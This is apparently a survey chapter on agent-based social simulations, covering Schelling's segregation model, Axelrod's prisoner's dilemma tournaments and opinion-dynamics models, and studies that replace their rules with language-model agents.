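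In the 20 versions that become mixed again, agents demand so much that they cannot coordinate. A neighbourhood ten squares in radius contains about 314 squares, or some 220 neighbours if 70% are occupied. In a random mixture, the share of like neighbours in a group this large is rarely more than seven points from 50%. An agent that demands 80% and moves only to squares that meet this demand will find nowhere to go, so almost every agent stays where it started, with fewer like neighbours than it wants. If agents instead move to any empty square, they keep moving and never settle. Boke and colleagues solved the problem by letting discontented agents accept any square better than their current one. Small chance clusters then grew until agents could meet their demands.

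This makes it harder to infer agents' tolerance from the pattern. In some versions, a mixed board can mean either that agents are easily satisfied or that they are so hard to satisfy that nobody can move. Boke and colleagues also point out that important studies of the model use rules from at least two of the classes, so the results of those studies cannot simply be combined.

### Discrimination, lending and law

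Schelling's model leaves out discrimination by lenders and landlords. Larooij and Törnberg describe a common objection that the model makes segregation seem to arise naturally from mutual dislike and ignores structural racism, white flight (white residents leaving as Black families arrive) and redlining (lenders refusing loans in districts they marked as risky, often because Black people lived there). It may also make collective remedies seem pointless. The notebook page *The Schelling Model* (2012) calls the model "extremely beautiful" but says it has "absolutely nothing to do with" the origins of racial segregation as practised in America.

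The model leaves out too much to explain how American cities became segregated. In an extreme example from Sakoda's own life, the state put him and his neighbours behind barbed wire because of their ancestry, regardless of whom they preferred to live near.

In the summary of his 1971 article, Schelling attributes some segregation to the practices of organisations, some to specialised communication systems and some to correlation with other characteristics, as when people sort themselves by income and income differs between groups. He studied only the part that results from individual choices. On this reading, the model shows that mild preferences could be sufficient to produce segregation, but not that they are necessary or that they produced the segregation in any particular city. Larooij and Törnberg make the same point about agent-based models in general, noting that different mechanisms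 can generate the same pattern. Some modellers nevertheless hold that explaining a pattern means growing it from simple rules.

The charge about white flight applies less well, because Schelling modelled that too. In a second model, each white resident leaves a neighbourhood once the number of white residents falls to that person's limit, and Black residents take the vacant homes. In Hegselmann's invented example of a neighbourhood with 100 homes, everyone stays if there are 90 white residents. If there are 60, those with the highest limits leave and 32 remain. That is too few for many of them, so the number falls to 11, then 3, then none. The neighbourhood tips when fewer than about 70 white residents are left, although some would have stayed with far fewer. But this model, too, takes people's limits as given, and it leaves out the lenders and estate agents who might profit from the panic.

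The defence of Schelling is sound, but it limits what his model can be used for. The model shows only what preferences could do, so a city council cannot use it to estimate how much of the city's segregation they account for. I think its main practical use is as a warning that abolishing discriminatory laws may not be enough to bring groups together if mild preferences remain.

### The shape of real preferences

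Whether preferences are enough to produce segregation in practice depends partly on their shape. An agent with a threshold of 0.5 is equally dissatisfied with 10% or 49% like neighbours, and equally satisfied with 51% or 90%. Real people may respond more gradually. Elizabeth Bruch and Robert Mare argued in *Neighborhood Choice and Neighborhood Change* (2006) that this difference is decisive. In their simulations, high segregation arose only when agents had thresholds, and survey answers suggested that real people do not have them.

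Arnout van de Rijt, David Siegel and Michael Macy disputed the result in a 2009 comment. They argued that gradual preferences can also segregate a population, and that much depends on the role of chance in people's choices. A simple calculation shows why chance matters. Suppose a household chooses between two vacant homes, one with 3/7 like neighbours and the other with 5/7, and the odds in favour of the second are

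e^(b · (5/7 − 3/7)) to 1,

where b is the household's sensitivity to the difference. If b is 2, it chooses the home with more like neighbours 64% of the time, and many moves will mix the groups. If b is 20, it does so more than 99% of the time. The preference is gradual in both cases, but only the second household consistently adds to segregation.

The 54 versions resolve only part of this dispute. Boke and colleagues found that segregation still occurs when discontented agents accept gradual improvements. However, their agents stop looking once they reach the threshold, whereas people with fully gradual preferences might move from a good neighbourhood to a slightly better one.

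In *Segregation That No One Seeks*, Muldoon, Smith and Weisberg (2010) found that simulated agents who preferred to be in the minority still tended to segregate if they cared about the make-up of their wider community. Similar patterns of segregation can therefore come from quite different motives, so researchers who want to know people's motives have to ask or observe them.

### Replacing one rule with a language model

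A modeller could describe a household and its street to a language model and ask whether the household would move, which might give preferences a more realistic shape. The two studies below do something narrower.

In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) changed one rule for one agent in Schelling's model. The board had 20 by 20 squares and about 320 agents, a fifth of them in the minority group, and the threshold was 0.7. Ordinary agents recognised their own kind by a label in the program. This one agent instead received a sentence from each neighbour, either "Sky is beautiful" or "Fire is beautiful". Its prompt told the LLM that it belonged to a team that liked only blue, or only red, and asked it to count each neighbour as similar or different. The program then computed the share of similar neighbours and moved the agent by the usual rule.

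The researchers first tested four sizes of one open model, Qwen3.5, on four messages of increasing difficulty, three times in each team. The smallest, with 0.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), often gave the wrong category. The 2-billion-parameter version classified most single messages correctly but never finished classifying three neighbours at once. The versions with 4 and 9 billion parameters got everything right. The researchers chose these models because they run on a laptop. All four are tiny by current standards, so the failures don't show what larger models can do.

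In the full simulation, the LLM made no measurable difference. With or without it, the share of contented agents rose from about 65% to nearly 100% within 60 steps. Twenty runs took about 2 seconds with the written rule and 8,917 seconds (about two and a half hours) with the LLM, which took about 7 seconds per decision. If all 320 agents had used the LLM one after another at that speed, a single run would have taken about 40 hours.

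The researchers found no effect, but their test would probably have missed one even if the LLM had classified every neighbour wrongly. One agent in 320 is only 0.3% of the population, and they estimated the share of contented agents only to within a range of up to ten percentage points. They also compared contentment rather than segregation, the outcome the model is known for.

The design is still useful for checking software because everything except the LLM stays the same, so a researcher can trace an error to it. Blando and colleagues recommend testing the LLM separately before putting it into a simulation. But the task had a correct answer fixed in advance, and the threshold remained a number in the program, so the experiment provides no evidence about whom people regard as similar or how many similar neighbours they want.

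### Neighbourhoods without groups

Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, gave the LLM the decision to move. They placed 225 LLM agents in nine residential blocks, each with room for 50. The agents belonged to no groups, and their satisfaction depended only on crowding. If r is the fraction of a block that is occupied, each resident's satisfaction is

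2r if r is at most 0.5, and 1.5 − r if r is higher.

Satisfaction reaches its maximum of 1 when a block is half full, so the best arrangement for everyone is 25 agents in each block. But agents prefer a crowded block to an equally underfilled one, which creates a conflict between private and common interests. For example, an agent in a block of 20 has a satisfaction of 0.8. If it moves to a block of 29, bringing that block to 30, its satisfaction rises to 0.9. The 19 agents it leaves behind fall from 0.8 to 0.76 each, and the 29 it joins fall from 0.92 to 0.90. The mover gains 0.1, while the others lose a total of 1.34.

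Li and colleagues ran the same society with six LLMs, using identical agents in each run. Agents based on OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini settled at about 86% of the highest possible total satisfaction. Those based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 reached 100%, with exactly 25 agents in every block. When the researchers added a public message board, o1-mini's result rose to 93%, while o3-mini's hardly changed.

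Li and colleagues call the first kind of model, which also includes Qwen2.5-7B, "Adaptive Egoists" and the second "Altruistic Optimizers". They classified 54% of the Gemini agents' actions and none of the o3-mini agents' actions as altruistic, meaning that the action raised total satisfaction without benefiting the agent.

"Altruistic" is a generous label, because the prompt told agents to consider both their own satisfaction and the total. A model that moved for the common good may simply have given more weight to the total, or worked out the best arrangement more accurately. The percentages may also rest on few decisions, since Gemini's 53.8% altruistic and 38.5% mutually beneficial actions match 7 and 5 out of 13.

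The study does show that the choice of LLM can decide the outcome of a simulation. With the same blocks, satisfaction rule and prompt, one supplier's model produced an uneven society and another's produced a perfectly balanced one. A modeller who writes the agents' rule can see how selfish they are, but one who uses an LLM has to measure this, and it may change when the model does. The six models date from 2024 and 2025, so their individual scores are already of limited use.

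Li and colleagues suggest that the "egoists" are better suited to simulating people, because people are also imperfectly rational and respond to social norms. That is plausible, but the experiment included no human participants. They propose running it with people next, which would show whether either kind of model chooses where to live as people do.

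## Cooperation in repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments

In the residential blocks that Li and colleagues simulated, an agent could move for a small gain and leave its neighbours with a much larger loss. The prisoner's dilemma reduces this kind of conflict to two players and two choices. Each player cooperates or defects without knowing what the other will do. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting therefore earns more whatever the other player does, yet two defectors earn less than two cooperators. Game theorists call the four payoffs T (temptation, 5), R (reward, 3), P (punishment, 1) and S (sucker's payoff, 0).

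When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can respond to the other's earlier moves, so a player who defects now may score fewer points later. How many fewer depends on the opponent, and no single strategy is best against all opponents.

### Axelrod's two tournaments

Around 1980 Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan who later built a model of how cultures spread, invited people to submit computer programs that would play the repeated game. The entrants to the first tournament were mainly experts in game theory (Axelrod, 1980, *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*). Each of the 14 programs, or strategies, played every other, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random, and the strategy with the highest average score won.

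The winner was tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport. It cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did in the previous round. Tit for tat cannot outscore its opponent within a match, because it defects only after the opponent has. Over ten rounds against a strategy that always defects, it scores 9 points to the defector's 14. But two tit-for-tat players earn 30 points each, while two constant defectors earn 10 each. If each strategy plays the other and a copy of itself, tit for tat totals 39 points and constant defection 24.

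The second tournament had 63 strategies. The players no longer knew how long a match would last, so they could not plan to defect safely in the final round. Tit for tat won again. According to Axelrod, it succeeded because it was "nice" (never the first to defect), quick to retaliate, forgiving, free of envy and simple.

He then let the strategies reproduce. In each generation, a strategy's new share of the population was

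old share · (its average score / the population's average score).

The mix of opponents changed along with the ranking. Paul Harrington's entry had come eighth in the second tournament partly by exploiting weaker programs. As those programs died out, it scored fewer points and eventually died out too. Tit for tat became the most common strategy and was still gaining after a thousand generations.

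### When tit for tat can resist invasion

Suppose that everyone plays tit for tat and that, after each round, the chance of another round is w. Each player expects a total of

R + wR + w²R + … = R / (1 − w).

A newcomer that always defects gets T in the first round and P in every later round, for an expected total of T + wP / (1 − w). This is no better than cooperating if w is at least (T − R) / (T − P), which is 1/2 with these payoffs. A newcomer that alternates between defecting and cooperating gets T, S, T, S and so on, for an expected total of (T + wS) / (1 − w²). This is no better than cooperating if w is at least (T − R) / (R − S), which is 2/3.

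No other newcomer needs checking. Tit for tat remembers only one move, so its opponent is always in one of two situations, about to meet either cooperation or defection. The best reply to it must therefore be to cooperate throughout, defect throughout or alternate. Tit for tat resists invasion if

w ≥ max((T − R) / (T − P), (T − R) / (R − S)) = 2/3.

The rules of Axelrod's second tournament gave a 0.346% chance of ending after each round, so w was far above this level.

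The condition does not explain how cooperation begins. If everyone always defects and w is 0.9, a lone tit-for-tat player expects 9 points per match, while the defectors expect 10 from one another. A small group of tit-for-tat players can still get established because they expect 30 points from each other, so they outscore the defectors if more than 1 in 21 of their matches (about 5%) are within the group. The condition also does not keep out players who always cooperate. These players do equally well among tit-for-tat players, and if they become common, defectors can exploit them.

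These tournaments represent each person as a fixed strategy and measure success by total points. They leave out the ways people can misunderstand the rules, grow fond of a partner or change their minds about what they want. They can therefore show which strategies do well against which others, but not whether people follow them.

### Rerunning the second tournament

The strategies from Axelrod's second tournament survive as Fortran code, but the final program that ran them does not. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the code working with minimal changes and repeated the tournament 25,000 times, because some strategies use random numbers. Tit for tat, the original winner, won about 63% of the reruns, so it was the most likely winner, but its victory depended partly on chance. An entry by Otto Borufsen, third in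 the original, won about 31%. It plays much like tit for tat but can break out of a run of mutual retaliation.

The biggest correction among the leaders was to Danny Champion's entry, which fell from second to twelfth. Its surviving code failed to reset a count of the opponent's cooperative moves between matches. Knight and colleagues fixed this but could not establish whether the error had affected the original result. The scores at the top are also close, with 2.88 points per round for tit for tat and 2.79 for Champion's entry.

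The field suited tit for tat because entrants knew that it had won the first tournament, and many wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it. On average, the strategies cooperated 75% of the time. When Knight and colleagues gave each move a 1% chance of flipping by accident, tit for tat lost its lead and finished below Borufsen's entry, which was now tenth. After one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting and average 2.5 points per round instead of 3, until another accident changes the pattern.

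Adding 209 later strategies changed the ranking more. The best of the original entries, Borufsen's, came 16th. Computer search had tuned eleven of the fifteen strategies above it. The usual lesson, that a simple reciprocal rule beats clever ones, holds for the strategies entered in Axelrod's tournament and for groups of strategies much like them.

### Language models among the classic strategies

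Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered LLM agents in seven repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments. Six of these began with 24 agents, two copies each of ten classic strategies, an agent using a Google model and an agent using an OpenAI model. Every agent played every other agent, and over five phases the strategies with the best scores gained copies while the others lost them. Before each move, the LLM received a prompt with the payoffs, the chance that the match would end and the moves so far. It had to give a written reason, followed by C (cooperate) or D (defect). The models made 31,949 decisions.

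The chance of ending after each round was 10%, 25% or 75%, so the chance of another round was 90%, 75% or 25%. Only 90% and 75% satisfy the 2/3 condition. The table shows the expected total from three ways of playing against tit for tat (ignoring the researchers' limit of 30 rounds), and how often the newer pair of models cooperated in the tournaments.

| Chance of ending | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
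|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 26.3 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 11.4 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 2% | 96% |

The Gemini model's behavior changed as the condition suggests, but the OpenAI model's did not. At 75%, the number of Gemini agents rose from 2 to 16, while the OpenAI agents had disappeared by the third phase. The condition is only a rough guide here because it describes a population in which every agent plays tit for tat, and these populations were mixed.

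The models' scores ranked between fourth and ninth out of twelve in the six tournaments, closer to the middle of the field, although Payne and Alloui-Cros call the models highly competitive. Each tournament ran only once, and given the reconstruction of Axelrod's tournament, small differences in survival deserve little weight. A gap between 2% and 96% cooperation, however, is too large to attribute to luck.

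The models did not simply play tit for tat. Tit for tat copies the opponent's last move, so it always cooperates after defecting against a cooperator. When each round had a 10% chance of being the last, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in that situation 20% of the time and GPT-4o mini 33%. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, added in the seventh tournament, did so 65% of the time. It also cooperated after 63% of the rounds in which it had cooperated and its opponent had defected, compared with 9% for the Gemini model in the same tournament.

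### Models that write the strategy

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, returned to Axelrod's format and asked LLMs to write complete strategies. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies in ordinary language, 25 of each for every style of prompt, and GPT-4o turned them into Python code. Researchers can read the resulting rule-based agents' code before using them, and the agents can play thousands of rounds without calling the LLM again. Against eleven standard programs written by people, the cooperative and neutral strategies did well and the aggressive ones did poorly.

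Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the study with four newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a population of twelve, copies of successful players repeatedly replaced players picked at random until everyone had the same attitude. When the population started with four players of each attitude, cooperation was the most common outcome for ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt style, and neutrality was the most common for the other two. The population became entirely aggressive in 2% to 27% of runs, compared with the 33% expected if attitude made no difference.

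The low figures for aggression are more informative than the count of ten out of twelve, because cooperative and neutral strategies often play almost identically and chance largely decides which of them takes over. The advantage over aggression was fragile. When eight of the twelve players started out aggressive and 10% of moves flipped by accident, aggression took over in 52% to 77% of runs, around the 67% expected from the starting shares.

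Since the prompt assigned the attitude, these results mainly measure how well a model can write each kind of strategy. The neutral strategies come closest to showing what a model does without such an instruction. In the original study, Willis and colleagues found that the neutral strategies usually cooperated first and then roughly followed tit for tat.

### Comparisons with human play

Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, had three older models play 100 rounds against opponents that defected at random, at various rates. They first tested the models' understanding of the rules and the record of play with questions. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people had in published experiments, and they forgave readily when the opponent defected less than 30% of the time. Llama 3 behaved more like people and exploited any opponent that did not always cooperate.

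Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) recruited their own human players for *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, but only ten. Their table shows the best model adjusting to a change in the opponent's strategy in 3.7 rounds, compared with 5.4 for people, but elsewhere they write that models adapt more slowly, so the study does not settle who adapts faster. The table also lists an average payoff of 4.25 for the model at 81% cooperation, which cannot be a per-round average because a cooperative move earns at most 3.

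In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) compared twelve openly available models with published human results in several games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, no model's cooperation rate fell within the range found in human studies. In a game where four players contribute to a common pool, eight of the eleven models compared made first-round contributions close to people's, but none matched what people contribute by the end. A one-round simulation would therefore have looked much more accurate than a ten-round one. All twelve models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so larger ones may do better.

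### What the models have already read

Axelrod's tournaments appear in many textbooks and articles, so an LLM's training data almost certainly describes them. This is an example of training-data contamination, in which a model is asked to reproduce an experiment or result that its training data already covers. A model that cooperates and retaliates may have inferred that this strategy scores well, or it may be repeating a well-known answer. The difference matters because a model that repeats the results of a famous experiment can match human behavior there and still fail in a new situation, where researchers have no human data to use instead.

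Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memorization could not have decided the outcomes of their tournaments, because matches ended at random points, some opponents were other LLMs, and models that had presumably read the same literature played differently. These facts make it unlikely that the models were repeating games they remembered. But textbooks explain that cooperation is the better strategy when a match is likely to continue and defection is better when it is not, so the Gemini model could have recalled that principle and applied it. Differences in training could also lead two models to learn different lessons from the same texts.

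Researchers have tried to separate recall from reasoning by disguising the game. Willis and colleagues avoided the language of game theory and presented the prisoner's dilemma as, for example, a negotiation over trade protocols. The models still produced typical game-theory strategies, apparently because they recognised the structure. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) describes a similar test with noughts and crosses and Nim, a game of taking objects from piles. The models played about as well with the new wording, and they often named the game from its rules alone. The paper presents this as evidence that the models reason during play. The result shows that they do not depend on familiar wording, but a model that has identified the game can still use what it remembers about it.

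Changing the payoffs is a better test, because the remembered answer is then wrong. Bin Tareaf did this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Normally, rejection leaves both with nothing, though people often reject low offers anyway. In the changed version, a player who rejected an offer received 40 points, so rejecting any offer below 40 earned more than accepting it. Every model faced the same offers, from 10 to 50 points, because if a model played against itself and made only generous offers, its response to low ones could not be observed.

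Only one of the twelve models set its limit where the new payoffs required, and it was the only one trained specifically to reason. Two moved their limits part of the way, two moved them in the wrong direction, and three never had a clear limit. Another had no limit until the payoffs changed, then adopted the one typical of people in the ordinary game. A model can fail this test without relying on recall, since a model with no limit follows neither the payoffs nor the remembered result.

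Models cannot rely on remembered answers when a game is new. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) compares people's and models' predictions of the payoffs in 121 new games. The reasoning model o1 came closer than ordinary language models both to people's judgements and to the correct values, but it was still some way from perfect. Some of this ability therefore does not depend on recalling a particular game. The study did not test whether a model would cooperate as people do.

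### Whether the written reasons explain the moves

The code of a classic strategy shows exactly why it made each move. An LLM agent can explain its moves in plain English, but Fontana and colleagues warn that an explanation requested from a model is only a retrospective justification and may be wrong.

Payne and Alloui-Cros think the reasons their models gave were part of the decision. The models wrote the reason before the move, and an LLM generates each word based on the words before it, so the reason could influence the move. Two LLMs labelled a tenth of the reasons, and the labels correlated with the models' moves. For example, when the match had a 75% chance of ending, the Gemini model mentioned its likely length in 99% of the labelled reasons and almost always defected. But this correlation does not show that the reasons caused the moves, since the prompt stated the chance of ending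 and could have influenced both.

Their most persuasive evidence comes from the models' mistakes. The Gemini model rarely cooperated when the match had a 75% chance of ending after each round. In one case where it did, it wrote that the match should last 4 rounds on average, when the correct figure was 1.33. An average of 4 rounds would mean a 25% chance of ending, at which cooperating with tit for tat is worthwhile. In a match that did have a 25% chance of ending, an OpenAI model wrote that both players had always cooperated, although its opponent had just defected, and it cooperated again. Both moves fitted the mistaken text better than the facts. The Gemini model also praised tit for tat as "nice", "retaliatory" and "forgiving", much as Axelrod had, so its text seems to draw on both recall and calculation.

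Other reasons fit the moves less well. GPT-4o mini wrote that the match had a 75% chance of ending, then cooperated to build trust, although there would probably be no next round in which to benefit from it. A few examples out of nearly 32,000 cannot show how often the stated reasons affected the moves. A more direct test would be to correct the 4 to 1.33 in the Gemini model's text, let the model continue from there and see whether it defected.

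The reason given for a move may omit some of what influenced it. In one model that Bin Tareaf tested, cooperation fell by 58 percentage points when the prompt listed the same two actions in the opposite order. A reason about trust or retaliation could not explain the drop, because the rules and payoffs had not changed.

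## How opinions and cultures spread

In simulations of opinion, agents change each other's minds, whereas the strategies in a prisoner's dilemma match respond to each other's moves but stay the same. Modellers use opinion simulations to study when people who influence one another end up agreeing, what they agree on, and why disagreement persists in places where nobody is isolated.

### A town before a referendum

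Robert Abelson, who had helped build the Simulmatics election model, published one of the first such simulations with Alex Bernstein in 1963. It followed the citizens of a town through a ten-week campaign before a local referendum. Each citizen had a position on the issue and a level of interest in it, used some news media and ignored others, and talked to particular people. Many written rules determined how the media and conversations changed each citizen's position and interest.

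Researchers have often cited the model but seldom analysed it in detail, according to Klaus Troitzsch's *An extended replication of Abelson's and Bernstein's community referendum simulation*, published in the online model library CoMSES Net. Troitzsch kept position and interest as separate quantities but changed their scale. Both started at random between 0 and 1 in the original, while the replication draws their starting values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, which makes the results easier to compare with attitude scales from large surveys. He also ran the simulation past the tenth week to find out whether positions and interest settle in the long run.

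A citizen in this model can be firmly against a proposal but hardly care about it, a combination that a single number cannot represent. The model has so many rules that it is hard to tell which of them produced a given result. Most later modellers instead gave each person one number and one rule.

### Three people and three rules

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe from the cycling example disagree about whether their employer should charge for parking. On a scale from 0 (completely against) to 100 (completely in favour), Ana is at 20, Ben at 40 and Chloe at 100. Ana and Chloe each talk only to Ben.

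In the rule that the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974, everyone repeatedly averages the opinions they hear:

x_i(t+1) = Σ_j w_ij · x_j(t),

where x_i(t) is person i's opinion in round t and w_ij is the weight that i gives to j's opinion. Each person's weights add up to 1. Let Ana and Chloe give half their weight to their own opinion and half to Ben's, and let Ben give half to his own and a quarter to each of theirs.

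| Round | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| 1 | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| 2 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| 3 | 45 | 50 | 55 |

All three opinions approach 50. This is below the plain average of the starting opinions, 53.3, because both of the others listen to Ben, so his opinion counts for half of the result (¼ · 20 + ½ · 40 + ¼ · 100 = 50). The gap between Ana and Chloe halves every round, from 80 to 40, 20 and 10. This factor of one half is the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights, so it depends on who listens to whom and how closely, not on anyone's opinion. DeGroot's rule therefore gives separate predictions for how fast a group agrees and what opinion it settles on.

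Under this rule any group whose members are all connected, directly or through others, will normally reach agreement, and many real groups don't. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen's model of 1990 adds an attachment to one's first opinion:

x_i(t+1) = (1 − s) · Σ_j w_ij · x_j(t) + s · x_i(0),

where s measures stubbornness. With s at 0.2, the three settle at about 39, 48 and 65. They have moved much closer together, but further conversation changes nothing.

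Bounded confidence explains lasting disagreement differently, by assuming that people ignore opinions too far from their own. Guillaume Deffuant and colleagues published a version in 2000, and Rainer Hegselmann, who later traced the history of Schelling's checkerboard, published another with Ulrich Krause in 2002. In Hegselmann and Krause's version,

x_i(t+1) = the average of all x_j(t) that lie within ε of x_i(t),

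including i's own opinion. Suppose the three colleagues now all hear one another and ε is 30. Ana and Ben are 20 points apart, so both move to 30. Chloe is 60 points from Ben, listens to nobody and stays at 100. The group has split for good. If ε is 60, Ben and Chloe do influence each other. The opinions move to 30, 53 and 70, which are all within 60 points of one another, and in the next round everyone arrives at 51. At an ε of 59 the group would still have split.

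Either stubbornness or closed minds can divide a group, so, as with segregation, the pattern alone isn't enough to identify the cause. All three rules only average opinions, so no one can end up with an opinion more extreme than the most extreme one in the group at the start.

### Axelrod's culture model

Robert Axelrod turned from cooperation to culture in a 1997 article, *The Dissemination of Culture*. According to *Diversity in Axelrod's Social Adaptation Model* (Villegas-Febres and Castillo-Felisola, 2025), he asked why any differences survive if people become more alike whenever they interact.

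An agent's culture is a list of features, such as language, religion, food, music and dress. Each feature takes one of q possible traits. The agents sit on a grid, start with random traits, and follow these rules:

1. Pick an agent and one of its four neighbours at random.
2. Let them interact with a probability equal to the share of features on which they have the same trait.
3. If they interact, the agent copies one trait on which the two differ.
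4. Repeat until nothing can change.

Suppose Ana and Ben share two of five traits. They have a 40% chance of interacting, and if they do, they then share three traits and their chance of interacting next time rises to 60%. Similarity and contact therefore reinforce each other. But suppose Ana copied Ben's taste in music, and her old taste was the only trait she shared with Chloe, her neighbour on the other side. Ana and Chloe now have nothing in common, so their chance of interacting falls from 20% to zero. They can interact again only if one of them picks up a matching trait from someone else. The process stops when every pair of neighbours is either identical or completely different, leaving uniform regions with permanent borders.

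The number of regions that remain depends strongly on q, the number of possible traits per feature. In Axelrod's runs with 100 agents and five features, an average of one region remained with five traits per feature, about three with ten, and twenty with fifteen. More traits make neighbours more likely to start with nothing in common. With five features, the chance of this is (1 − 1/q)⁵, which is 33% for five traits and 71% for fifteen. Villegas-Febres and Castillo-Felisola ran the model on grids of up to 3,600 agents and found that on large grids the switch from a single culture to many happens abruptly, at about 28 traits per feature.

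Bounded-confidence models also prevent contact between agents who differ too much, but the modeller sets that limit. Axelrod's agents can interact with anyone who shares at least one of their traits, and permanent borders between cultures still form.

### Replacing the formula with conversation

With a language model, agents can talk to each other instead of averaging their opinions. Each agent reads what others have written and writes a reply, which software or another LLM scores on a scale. Yun-Shiuan Chuang, Agam Goyal and colleagues ran an influential early version in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (2024). Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann recount in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) that these agents talked in pairs over several rounds and moved towards the scientifically accurate view. Giving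 the agents human-like personas did not remove this tendency. Cisneros-Velarde writes in *On the Principles behind Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) that instructing them to favour information that confirmed their beliefs could break the consensus.

A simulation in which agents correct their false beliefs by talking to each other is of little use for studying how such beliefs last. The result is also ambiguous, because the accurate side of a factual question may have better arguments, so questions of taste or value make a clearer test.

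Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, used such questions to test DeGroot's two predictions. They assigned each of 20 agents a position for, against or neutral on one of eight subjects, including Bitcoin, veganism and the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo. All the agents ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Over 80 rounds, each read its own last statement and its neighbours' statements and wrote a new one. The researchers prompted self-confident agents to give their own view a weight of 80% and open-minded agents to give theirs 60%, with the rest divided equally among their neighbours.

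The prediction about speed held up well. If λ is the second-largest eigenvalue, disagreement should halve every

ln 2 / (−ln λ)

rounds. That is one round for Ana, Ben and Chloe, and 6.6 rounds if λ is 0.9. The measured halving times followed this curve closely. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of opinions ended at 0.083 on average. In the Bitcoin runs, it had started at about 0.4.

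DeGroot's weighted average correctly predicted whether a group would end up for, neutral or against in 32% of cases, slightly below the 33% expected from guessing. Yazici and colleagues then ran 150 simulations on Bitcoin and veganism that started with large majorities on one side. Groups that began against Bitcoin tended to stay against it, while groups that began in favour could end up against. On veganism, groups drifted towards approval.

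The agents reached agreement about as fast as DeGroot's theory predicts, but this is less impressive than it looks because the prompts instructed them to use DeGroot's weights. When Yazici and colleagues left out the self-weights, the final spread of opinion was about twice as large. The theory's failure to predict which opinion the agents would settle on is harder to dismiss, since that opinion had little to do with the ones they were given at the start.

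### Influence or a shared bias

Adding a term to the formula can represent this drift. Suppose that in every round Ana, Ben and Chloe put 80% of their weight on DeGroot's average and 20% on a fixed opinion of 90, which none of them held at the start. After ten rounds all three are at about 86. If they never speak, and each instead puts 80% on their own current opinion and 20% on 90, they are at 82, 85 and 91 after ten rounds. They agree almost as closely as when they spoke, although none of them has influenced the others. Agreement among LLM agents is therefore weak evidence of influence when they all get the same leaning from one model.

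Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, measured how much each of these terms matters. They had groups of 30 agents, using one of three open models, post about climate change, vaccines or gun control, then fitted several formulas to the resulting opinions. Adding a built-in opinion for each model and topic reduced the error in predicting a group's average opinion by up to 88%. Friedkin and Johnsen's attachment to a first opinion added very little. Its weight never exceeded 0.04, even though the prompts repeatedly restated the agents' assigned stances. Giving extra weight to like-minded neighbours, a milder form of bounded confidence, also made almost no difference.

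For Llama 3.1 on gun control, on a scale from −1 to +1, the fitted rule was approximately

next opinion = 0.67 · own current opinion + 0.004 · neighbours' average + 0.04 · first opinion + 0.29 · 0.85.

The final 0.85 is the built-in opinion. If the neighbours average 0.75, an agent that starts at −1 settles at about 0.64 and one that starts at +1 at about 0.87. Agents that start at opposite ends of the scale therefore end up on the same side, with almost no influence from their neighbours. Llama 3.1 was the extreme case, whereas neighbours had a weight of 0.16 for Gemma 3 on gun control and 0.17 for Qwen3 on vaccines. Probine and colleagues caution that the built-in term may also absorb the effects of the prompts and of the software that scored the posts, so it shouldn't be read as the model's conviction.

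One of those other effects is a tendency to agree with the statement in a question. Brockers and colleagues separated it from a real leaning by asking each question in two opposite forms, such as whether climate change is an important issue and whether it is not. Suppose a model answers +1.5 to the first form and −0.5 to the second, on a scale from −2 to +2. Reversing the question reverses the sign of a leaning but not of a tendency to agree, so half the difference between the answers, 1, is the leaning, and half their sum, 0.5, is the tendency to agree.

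They applied a fuller version of this reasoning to conversations between two agents, using six LLMs and twelve statements. Opinions usually stopped changing after one or two exchanges. The leaning on the topic explained more of the movement than any other single factor in all six models. The tendency to agree was strong in Llama, negligible in GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, and reversed in Qwen. In GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, the other agent's influence was about as large as the topic leaning or larger, but opinions also moved least in these two models.

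Brockers and colleagues also tried to change the leaning itself by training five versions of an open model, Mixtral, on Telegram messages about climate change, one for each level of agreement. The version trained on strong denial moved towards denial, whereas the ordinary models told to deny climate change drifted back towards concern. Training appears to hold an agent to its assigned opinion better than a prompt does, though the evidence comes from one model and one topic.

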